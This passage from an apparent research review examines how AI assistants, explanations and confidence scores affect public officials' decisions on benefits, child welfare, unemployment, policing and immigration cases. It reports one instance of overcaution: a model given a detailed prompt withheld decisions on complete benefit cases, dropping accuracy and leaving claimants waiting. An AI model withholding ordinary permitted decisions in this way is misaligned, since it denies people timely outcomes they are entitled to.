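|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45, so a chatbot has to be right at least 81% of the time to improve accuracy overall. On hard questions, 17% is enough. The 81% figure is rough because only four of the questions were easy. It is still relevant to government officials, who usually know their own programme better than these caseworkers did. More questions are easy for them, so a chatbot has to be right more often to help them.

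The caseworkers couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust. But if caseworkers trusted the chatbots more, they would also accept more mistakes, so they need a way to tell which suggestions are right.

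In their experiment, Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools, who could therefore compare a suggestion only with what they already knew. At work, they could look up the rule. The researchers propose adding word-for-word quotations from policy documents to the suggestions and are studying whether this improves accuracy. They warn that it will work only if caseworkers have the time and motivation to check. In the experiment, 37% of participants failed a test of whether they had read the instructions carefully.

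The experiment was inspired by a real chatbot, which the company Nava designed to draw only on approved sources, link to them and reply "I don't know the answer" when a question is outside its scope. The chatbot answered 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a smaller set that the researchers rephrased as open questions, which are closer to what a caseworker would type. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, also reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time.

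### When AI decides although facts are missing

Unlike a test question, a real case file may not contain enough information for an answer. Suppose an employer permanently cuts a woman's hourly pay from $35 to $25, when similar jobs nearby pay $32 to $38. She quits within a week and claims unemployment benefits. Under Colorado's rules, the adjudicator must establish whether the cut was unreasonable and whether she objected to it. The file doesn't show whether she objected or whether her colleagues' pay also fell, so the adjudicator should ask about both before deciding.

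In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems recognise such gaps. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment rules, based on the department's training materials. In 56% of the questions, they left out one to four facts an adjudicator would need, so the correct answer was that the case was inconclusive. Each system received the same statutes and official guidance. The researchers first used a short general prompt, then one that told the systems to withhold a decision when critical information was missing.

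| System | General prompt: complete cases | General prompt: facts missing | Detailed prompt: complete cases | Detailed prompt: facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not reported | not reported |

With the general prompt, the systems were right in only 15% of the cases with missing facts on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of these cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify her. The prompt probably made the problem worse, since it included the instruction to give a "clear determination" and left out the possibility that a case could be inconclusive. But an official might well write a similar prompt. She would then receive a decision with a paragraph of reasoning, and could easily overlook that nobody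 had established a fact required for the decision.

The detailed prompt helped, but it made GPT 5.2 too cautious. The model recognised 90% of incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68% because it withheld decisions it could have made. An agency that used it would send people unnecessary questions and keep them waiting for money.

Afane and colleagues developed SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), which splits the task into steps. One instance of a language model lists what the statute, guidance and case law require. A second checks each requirement against the facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. A third reviews both lists and can overturn the second instance's assessments. The system decides the case only if no critical gap remains. Otherwise it lists the missing facts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC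 was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the second and third steps, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%, so the separate review seems to help with those cases.

An official can check a list of requirements against the file even if she knows nothing about language models. But the researchers made their incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones, while in real files a fact may be ambiguous, or the parties may disagree about whether it matters. SPEC also accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the account contradicts, so a clerk's wrong date could satisfy a requirement. Nobody has yet tested whether adjudicators make better decisions with these lists.

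### Case notes in Canadian child welfare

Child welfare files are even harder, because they grow for months and the relevant facts change. At a large Canadian agency, caseworkers agree on a service plan with each family and record every visit, call and email in case notes. The plan might say that a father will learn ways to control his anger. The agency wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could track families' progress towards such goals.

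The researchers ran a small model on local computers to protect the families' data. For each note, the model wrote a summary and then answered yes or no to whether the note showed progress on an activity in the plan. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and consulted colleagues at the agency about unclear ones. The researchers compared the two sets of answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

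Kappa was 0.604 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, but 0.402 for those that lasted 233 to 387 days and 0.470 for longer ones. In the 233-to-387-day group, the model wrongly found progress in 47% of the notes that the researcher had judged irrelevant to the plan. The tool was least reliable in long, complicated cases, where a new caseworker would most want help with the file.

Some errors came from the model's lack of local knowledge. It missed a mother's admission to hospital because the note used the hospital's initials and the name of a mental-health form. It also treated general remarks about support or safety as progress, although these words have specific meanings in child welfare. Removing names to protect privacy caused more errors, because the model could no longer identify which parent had done what the plan required. A better prompt or model might fix some of these problems.

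The plan could also be out of date. For example, it might call for better communication between a parent and child after the parent has been placed under house arrest and can no longer visit. In the longest cases, fewer and fewer notes related to the plan as caseworkers dealt with new problems, such as drug use or criminal charges. A tool that reports only "no progress" could suggest that the family or the caseworker had failed. It would be more useful to report that the plan is five months old and that recent notes concern something else, so the caseworker can decide whether the plan needs to change.

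Other disagreements had no clear answer. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits herself. Managers might not count this as progress because mediation was not her job, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. The researcher's labels are therefore informed judgements, and a kappa below 1 partly reflects questions on which trained people also disagree.

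### Sources, gaps and open questions

In the claim where the assistant's summary left out the March email, the following display might have exposed the mistake:

| What the tool shows | What it would show in this case | What the caseworker still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements of the rule | The office overpaid her, and she reported the change late | Whether the list is complete |
| Source for each fact | Payslips and payments for April; a clerk's entry in May | Whether the source supports the fact |
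| Gaps | The May entry shows when the clerk recorded the change, not when she reported it | Whether the answer is elsewhere in the file |
| Documents read | Payslips and letters, but no emails from March | The documents the tool did not read |
| Open question | When and how did she tell the office? | Whether to search the mailbox, ask her, or both |

The case for such a display rests mostly on officials being able to check what it contains. None of the studies compared officials who saw sources or gaps with officials who did not. Colorado's assistant was good at suggesting questions but did not improve the average questionnaire. More questions also mean more work for claimants, so an agency should count how many it sends and how often the answers change a decision.

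Caseworkers need some information about the tool itself, mainly where it tends to fail. If a summariser often misses local abbreviations or gets worse as files grow longer, caseworkers should know this before they open a long file, so that they can read more of it themselves. A short note based on tests on the agency's own files would be enough. A breakdown of which words most influenced each summary would take longer to read and would leave out the documents the model never processed.

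Officials also need permission to leave a question open. American unemployment agencies must decide claims by a deadline, and an adjudicator who waits for an employer's reply may miss it. If the agency measures her only by the number of claims she closes, she has a reason to decide without the employer's information, even when her screen lists it as missing.

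## Did explanations improve officials' decisions in experiments?

Once the file is complete, officials often decide the case with an AI recommendation or risk score on the screen. Experiments have not shown that adding an explanation improves these decisions on average, which matches the pooled results from other fields. But few experiments have tested this directly. Of those described here, only one tested explanations on serving officials in real cases. The others used invented cases or old records, and several measured trust or recruited people who had never worked for an agency.

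### A field experiment in six job centres

When someone registers as unemployed in one EU country, a counsellor at the public employment service has to judge whether that person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers gave 156 counsellors in six job centres a statistical model to help them. The model used 95 facts about the person and the job centre to rate the risk as low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep or replace the rating, and then stated how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 5.

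In three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw a feature attribution, which listed the six facts with the largest Shapley shares. All six had raised the risk if the candidate was high-risk, and all six had lowered it if the candidate was low-risk. For a medium-risk candidate, three had raised it and three had lowered it. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres did not see this list.

*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations made counsellors slightly more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions.

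Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, studied where the extra confidence came from. They inferred from counsellors' assessments which facts they treated as strong causes of long unemployment, and found that confidence rose when the explanation listed those facts. The researchers call this increase unwarranted, because the list describes how the model works and doesn't show that those facts keep people out of work. Agreement between a counsellor and the model might be a good sign if they had learned from different experience, but both had probably learned from the same agency's past clients.

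*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports that counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a fact about which they held a conflicting belief. The researchers judged the decisions against data, collected in December 2021, on which candidates had stayed unemployed. For example, the model tended to associate a college degree with a higher risk of staying unemployed. A counsellor who believes that degrees help people find work may see "college education" among the reasons for a high rating and lower the rating for that reason, giving too little thought to the candidate's age, which is also listed. Wan and colleagues think that explanations cause such mistakes by drawing attention to the disputed fact and away from others.

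This finding is compatible with a negligible average effect, since explanations may have helped in other cases.

The experiment has two weaknesses. For technical reasons, the researchers could not randomly assign individual counsellors, so they assigned whole job centres. With three centres in each group, a difference between the groups could reflect the local job market. The researchers report that counsellors in different centres were comparable, and think it highly unlikely that differences between centres explain the results on confidence. The pandemic also began halfway through the experiment, so a model trained on earlier years was used to predict who would find work in a very unusual year.

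### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

Prior beliefs also mattered in a Dutch police experiment. In May 2021, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen sent a survey to about 400 street-level officers for *‘Just like I thought’*, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios. Each scenario described a crime, such as a robbery of a cash machine, and asked the officer to choose between two locations to help close off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of them.

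The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location most of them would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for instance, officers would expect to wait near the motorway, because the robbers usually escape that way in fast cars. The researchers then randomly varied whether the AI recommended the favoured location and whether it gave a reason, such as that robbery suspects often flee via the motorway.

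Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. They trusted it 0.38 points more when it matched the usual professional judgement (p = 0.003). Explanations raised trust by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.328). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation.

Selten and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that prior knowledge matters far more than explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations runs from −0.13 to 0.40 points, so the true effect could be as large as that of professional judgement. Their claim that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought is also too strong. Officers rated their trust in unexplained advice that went against the usual judgement at 4.73 on average, above the middle of the scale.

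The experiment also can't show whether explanations improved decisions, because the scenarios had no right answer. An officer who ignores advice to wait away from the motorway is using her experience well if robbers still flee that way, but making a mistake the AI could have prevented if they have changed their habits.

A later experiment did define right answers. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online participants to choose where a patrol should start. In each of eight rounds, they read notes like those in an officer's diary, chose a location, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. The AI was right in four rounds. Participants saw no explanation, a text, a chart, or both. The explanations gave the AI's confidence, the percentage each factor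 contributed, and whether there had been a similar case.

None of the explanations helped the online participants follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, though they found the chart, and the chart with text, more useful than no explanation. The retired officers made no better decisions when they saw text and chart together, but they trusted the AI more, rating their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other versions. Only about three officers saw each version, so one or two unusually trusting officers could account for that difference.

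The explanations may have failed because participants could do little with them. Learning that a factor contributed 45% to a prediction doesn't help anyone check whether the prediction is right. One officer did find it useful to learn that there was a military unit in the area, because the police would then have to plan a joint operation, but an officer can act on that fact without knowing how the AI weighed it.

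Another retired officer objected to any use of AI in predictive policing, on the grounds that a system cannot be trained to do police work. This officer was in the group that received no explanations, but explaining a single patrol recommendation would hardly have answered the objection.

### When people can see the rules

The most favourable result comes from an experiment on immigration decisions. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) asked participants to grant or refuse 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit in the Netherlands. Participants made some decisions without an algorithm. For others, they saw a recommendation from either a machine-learning model, with an estimate of its certainty, or a program that applied fixed rules. With the fixed rules, they could also look at the rules and the input data. Half of each system's recommendations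 were wrong, for example because someone had entered the wrong data or a rule did not suit the case.

The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30:

| Participants | No algorithm | Machine learning | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| With experience | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| All | 23.2 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

Janssen and colleagues attribute the advantage of fixed rules over machine learning to transparency, since participants could see how the program had reached its recommendation. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the type of algorithm and the explanation, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

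The gain over working alone is also surprising, because a yes-or-no recommendation that is wrong half the time gives no information about the right answer. Anyone who always followed the recommendations would have got 15 of the 30 cases right. Participants probably benefited from something else on the screen, such as the rules, or from having a reason to look at the case again.

If the rules helped, it may have been because they resembled the law. A participant who reads that the program refused an application because of the applicant's income can check the income against the file and the rule against the legislation. Doing so also gives her a start on the legal reasons for her decision, which a list of Shapley shares would not.

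Experience made a larger difference than the type of algorithm. Experienced participants got 3.3 more cases right on average than the others, while fixed rules led to 1.2 more correct decisions than machine learning. The advantage of fixed rules was about the same for both groups, so experience and understandable algorithms didn't reinforce each other, although Janssen and colleagues stress the combination.

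Participants counted as "experienced" if they had applied for a Dutch permit themselves. Most participants were master's students preparing for government work, because the researchers could not recruit enough staff at the immigration service. Applying for a permit is different from deciding hundreds of applications, so an agency can't infer from the result how much its senior staff would gain. The researchers also used only cases with undisputed answers, where reading the rule helps most.

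### How people treat advice without an explanation

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments that tested for automation bias and selective adherence, the two habits that explanations might reduce or worsen. The experiments did not test explanations, but an explanation can correct these habits only if officials have them.

Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board and had to choose which of three teachers would lose her job. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that human consultants had.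 The table shows how many followed the score by dismissing the teacher who had the lowest one:

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated both kinds of score alike, and the civil servants followed the algorithm's scores less often than the consultants'. These results are evidence against a general tendency to defer to computers. But participants saw the contradictory evaluation next to the score. An agency official may have to search a long file to find a contradiction, and may not look for one.

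It is also unclear whether participants were right to reject the score, since the researchers had told them it was 95% accurate. Anyone who believed that figure had good reason to follow the score, so an explanation that made officials even more sceptical could have made their decisions worse.

To test for selective adherence, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan-sounding surname in half the cases. In the second experiment, citizens of Dutch descent dismissed her 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch name. This is weak evidence, because the difference is significant only if one assumes in advance that the Moroccan-sounding name could not make dismissal less likely. Most of the difference came from the group that saw scores from consultants, where the rate rose from 6.2% to 12.9%. In the group that saw scores from an algorithm, it rose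 only from 10.6% to 11.6%, but the contrast between the two groups could be due to chance.

The civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan-sounding name 5.0% of the time and the one with the Dutch name 8.3% of the time. They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and many mentioned the scandal in their answers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

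Selective adherence may be stronger in real decisions, where officials don't expect researchers to study what they do. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Stevenson of Kentucky court records, which found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. An agency that tests explanations should therefore compare their effects for different groups.

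### Can an explanation make decisions fairer?

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such bias with explanations in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They recruited 48 Americans online and asked them to grant or deny parole. The profiles came from real criminal records, which the researchers altered so that ethnicity and sex had no connection with reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against which ethnic group, and which inputs contributed to the bias.

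The recommendations were right only half the time, and the charts showed randomly generated figures. The charts could therefore make participants think about bias, but could not help them tell which recommendations were wrong. Participants' accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

The researchers measured fairness as the difference in each participant's accuracy between black and white candidates, regardless of which group was judged less accurately. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 11.1 with the AI and the chart. Most other measures showed similar falls, as did differences between men and women. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and gaps measured this way shrink as the number of decisions grows.

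Suppose someone has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, black or white. With four candidates from each group, he might get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the average gap such a person would have by chance alone.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Gap between ethnic groups | Gap expected by chance |
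|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| AI recommendation and chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The gap therefore fell by about as much as one would expect if neither the AI nor the chart had changed anyone's behaviour. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter significantly, but the results are too close to what chance would produce to be good evidence that the charts worked.

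The researchers also report that participants became better at denying parole to the right people. The average share of correct denials rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. The 45% figure is misleading for a similar reason. Half of the candidates had reoffended, and participants working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The average can be lower because it counts every participant equally, including those who denied parole only once or twice and were wrong.

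Even without these problems, most of the significant differences wouldn't show what the chart added, because they were between having no AI and having both the AI and the chart. The chart also lowered the software's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

### What lay participants can and can't show

Experiments with lay people are cheap and can expose problems with a design before it reaches an agency. In the parole study, participants correctly identified which group the chart showed as disadvantaged only about 60% of the time, even after a training video. That result is enough to show that the chart is confusing, without testing it on judges. A lay sample can also be large enough to compare several explanations. In the patrol experiment, the researchers found only 12 retired officers but 180 online participants.

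Experiments on lay people can't show how an explanation interacts with what officials know. In the job-centre experiment, explanations did harm when they conflicted with counsellors' beliefs. Lay people with no beliefs about unemployment would not have that problem, but they would also be less likely to notice a real mistake by the system. They don't have to defend their decisions to a superior or a court, or make the same kind of decision forty times a week.

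Participants in these experiments should know the task as well as the people who normally do it, and recruiting officials does not ensure this on its own. The civil servants in the school-board experiment worked for ministries, municipalities and the police, among others, so few can have had experience hiring teachers. Citizens were reasonable participants there, because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

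Some recent trials have involved working staff, but they did not test whether explanations improve decisions. The adjudicators in Colorado tried an assistant that drafted questions, and the caseworkers in the food-assistance experiment saw suggestions that varied in accuracy but not in explanation.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Were the participants officials? | Did explanations vary? | Outcome measured | Result |
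|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job centres: Zejnilović and colleagues, Wan and colleagues | Yes, 156 counsellors | Yes | Accuracy, confidence | Negligible average effect, but worse decisions when explanations conflicted with beliefs |
| Escape routes: Selten and colleagues | Yes, 124 police officers | Yes | Trust, following the advice | No clear effect |
| Patrols: Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers and 180 lay people | Yes | Accuracy, trust | No better decisions |
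| Immigration: Janssen and colleagues | Mostly students | Yes, but together with the type of algorithm | Accuracy | More correct decisions with visible rules |
| School board, first two experiments: Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No, 1,509 citizens | No | Following the advice, fairness | No test of explanations |
| School board, third experiment: Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Yes, 1,345 civil servants | No | Following the advice, fairness | No test of explanations |
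| Parole: Daish and colleagues | No, 48 lay people | Yes | Accuracy, fairness | No change in accuracy, no reliable evidence on fairness |

The results probably conflict partly because people could detect the AI's errors in some tasks but not in others. In the immigration experiment, a participant could find a wrong input or an unsuitable rule by reading the screen. A job counsellor had no document that showed whether a candidate would find work within a year. An explanation could at most show her which information the model had used, and she had to judge whether anything relevant was missing.

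The explanations also differed in content. Only the program with fixed rules gave participants a direct way to test a recommendation, because it showed a condition that a case either met or did not. The job-centre model ranked facts by their influence, and the parole charts described the AI's bias in general but included nothing about the candidate.

Some of the results may only appear to conflict. The police survey, for example, measured trust, not whether decisions were right. Several experiments were also too small or too unevenly designed to rule out moderate effects in either direction, so "no significant effect" doesn't mean explanations made no difference.

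In the immigration, patrol and parole experiments, the AI's recommendations were right half the time, and an agency is unlikely to buy such an inaccurate system. When a system is right 95% of the time, officials see few errors and may stop looking for them. None of these experiments tested whether explanations would keep officials alert in that situation.

Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, nobody can yet tell which difference matters most. An agency could find out by running a test on closed cases whose right answers it knows. It would plant errors in the AI's recommendations, only some of which officials could detect from the case file, and randomly choose which officials see which explanation. If explanations help only with the detectable errors, the agency would know that they help by showing officials where in the file to look.

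## What helps officials notice when the AI is wrong?

To notice that an AI output is wrong, an official needs something to check it against, time to check it, and usually some knowledge the AI lacks. A description of how the model works rarely provides any of these. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which people who saw written explanations followed correct AI advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% for people who saw none. But they overruled wrong advice no more often (37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0%).

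### Why a description of the model rarely exposes an error

In the benefits example, the assistant left the claimant's March email out of its summary and proposed recovering the overpayment. If the official asks why, the assistant might answer that the claimant's pay rose in March and that the office's record changed in May. Both statements are true, but the official would not learn about the missing email from either of them.

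*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this kind of error "plausible but wrong". Its example is an AI that labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, such as praise for the special effects. Someone who reads only the highlights will agree, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason. If the assistant proposes recovery but cites the wrong payslip, the official may reject a correct proposal. Even if she suspects it is correct, she has to work through the claim herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

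Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only when it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI draws the path, she can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and the person and the AI together outperformed either alone every time. The explanations in the other 24 did not allow checking. In three of those, the combination still outperformed either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. These results support the argument that explanations help when they let people check the answer, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after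 the results were public. The five successful tasks were also very different from deciding a benefit claim, as they involved mazes and various kinds of question answering.

A check may also be able to prove one answer but not its opposite. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the maze may still have a solution. An email from March proves that the claimant reported her pay rise in time, but failing to find one proves little unless the official has searched every mailbox.

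People also have to use the checking tools they are given. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that 87% of participants in a chatbot experiment used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some checked its answers by asking the same chatbot again. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while listing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

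Putting the evidence on the same screen makes checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. Participants rated these documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or whether they saw an explanation. But they used the documents less when they also had an explanation.

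In an early version of the task with no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then gave participants five minutes per claim and asked whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research. An official who has the evidence and enough time may not need the AI's answer. An agency that buys the tool to save time therefore needs a way to check its answers that is faster than redoing the work.

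### When no fact in the file can settle the matter

Suppose a model predicts that a child is at high risk of harm in the next two years. The official can check what went into the forecast, such as whether an earlier report concerned this family or another with the same surname. She may also know that a violent partner moved out last week. But no document shows what will happen, so she can't verify the forecast itself.

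If the verification argument is right, explanations will do little for such decisions, which fits the negligible average effect in the job-centre experiment. Fok and Weld point out that two loan applicants with identical records can receive the same forecast, yet one may repay while the other defaults. It makes no sense to call a lender's trust in the forecast appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They propose judging trust by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

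To judge whether the AI is wrong, an official needs to know how often it is right in cases like the one being decided. Fok and Weld compare this to photography. A camera's automatic exposure usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it when they see a snowy landscape, without needing to know how the camera measures light.

Even this is impossible for questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether repayment would cause a family hardship. The official can check the rent and income and see what the AI overlooked, but then she has to make a judgement and defend it.

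### Recording one's own view first

One remedy is to make the official decide before she sees the AI's answer. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. It counters *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also shows her which cases to look at again, because she can see where she and the AI disagree, and it gives the agency a record of how often she changed her mind after seeing the AI's answer.

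The idea of having people answer before they see the AI's advice comes from older experiments. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises them as showing that measures that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance, although people rate these measures less favourably. The newer experiments on confidence and house prices, described below, can't show whether answering first helps, because every participant did so. The same is true of the patrol experiment with retired Dutch police officers.

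This measure takes time and effort on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. Officials may also defend their first answer only because they wrote it down, or enter anything to reach the next screen. An agency could limit the extra work by using the measure only for decisions that could seriously harm someone.

An official's first view is also useful only if it is independent, so they would have to form it from the original correspondence rather than the assistant's summary.

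Another way to keep officials thinking is to have the AI present evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Officials then have no recommendation to anchor on, but they have more to read, and the AI can still leave out a document.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong answers

Confidence scores can direct an official's limited time to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong, but calibration alone doesn't ensure that they do. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 claims and shows 80% confidence for every one. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the official find the 20 claims it got wrong.

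Now suppose the AI shows 90% confidence for 80 of the claims, of which it gets 72 right, and 40% for the other 20, of which it gets 8 right. It is still calibrated and still right on 80 claims in total. But the official can now accept the 90% answers and decide the other 20 claims herself. If she gets 70% of those right, that adds 14 to the AI's 72, and the total rises to 86.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, model this mathematically. If $h$ is the official's own chance of being right, $c$ the AI's confidence and $c^*$ the level at which the two are equally likely to be right, the best result she can achieve is

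$$\text{joint accuracy} = h \times P(c < c^*) + P(c \geq c^* \text{ and the AI is right})$$

In the example, the total is 0.7 × 20 + 72 = 86 correct out of 100 claims. This assumes that the official is as good at the 20 doubtful claims as at the rest. If those claims are hard for her as well as for the AI, and she gets only half of them right, the total is 82.

Li and Steyvers measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 when every answer has the same score, 0.75 in the example, and 1 when every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

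They tested the idea on 110 Americans online. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and learned which colour was right. Each participant worked with one of five AIs:

| AI accuracy | Separation of right from wrong answers | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
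|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was right less often than the others, but people did better with it than with the first three. An agency that compares products only by accuracy could therefore choose the one that helps its staff less.

The experiment is good evidence that people can use such scores, but the conditions were favourable. Counting coloured dots involves no law, and participants saw the right answer after every round, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. In real systems, the scores may also be less good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers found large differences in this ability among language models, and note that improving it usually requires changing the model or its training, whereas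 calibration can often be corrected afterwards. An agency has to test the scores on its own cases, and its officials will still tend to miss errors the AI makes with high confidence.

### Showing what the AI did not use

Officials often have information that the AI lacks, but they may not know what the AI is missing. A caseworker who assumes that a risk score already reflects a mother's hospital stay may not adjust for it.

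*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how much a fact adds to an AI's answers. The method estimates the best results anyone could achieve using both the AI's answers and the fact, then subtracts the best results achievable with the AI's answers alone. Suppose a benefits office finds that it could get at most 80 of 100 claims right using the AI's answers alone, and 85 if it also used the date of each claimant's first email. The date adds five correct decisions, so the office should show it next to the AI's answer.

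Their experiment tested the reverse, showing people information that the AI has and they lack. The researchers asked 421 Americans to guess the prices of 12 houses from six facts, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate. They disguised two facts, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that the AI could use them but people could not. Some participants also saw a chart of Shapley shares, and others saw the same chart with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's guesses. The researchers chose the highlights using other people's earlier guesses.

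The AI's estimate alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding the Shapley chart made no difference, with a reduction of 5.88 points, but the chart with highlights reduced the error by 6.94 points. With a second AI that had no access to the disguised facts, the highlighted chart reduced the error by only 5.31 points. Highlights therefore seem to help when the AI has useful information to add.

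This result suggests that the verification argument is slightly too strict, since nobody could verify a house price from six facts. But Guo and colleagues measured improvement over people alone, which is easier to achieve than outperforming both people alone and the AI alone.

The method also shows how much information people leave unused. In data from an experiment on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After seeing the AI's predictions, people made judgements that contained only about 30%.

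An agency needs many past cases with known outcomes to use the method, and it can measure only recorded facts. It also has to check whether the law allows it to use a fact that improves predictions. In the video data, for example, people seemed to rely more than the AI did on whether someone in the video had dark skin. A simpler alternative is a fixed note on the screen, such as "this score does not use health records or anything from the last month", but none of these experiments tested one.

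### Learning from past outcomes

Officials can learn when to trust an AI if they find out whether its earlier answers were right. Berger and colleagues looked for this effect in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

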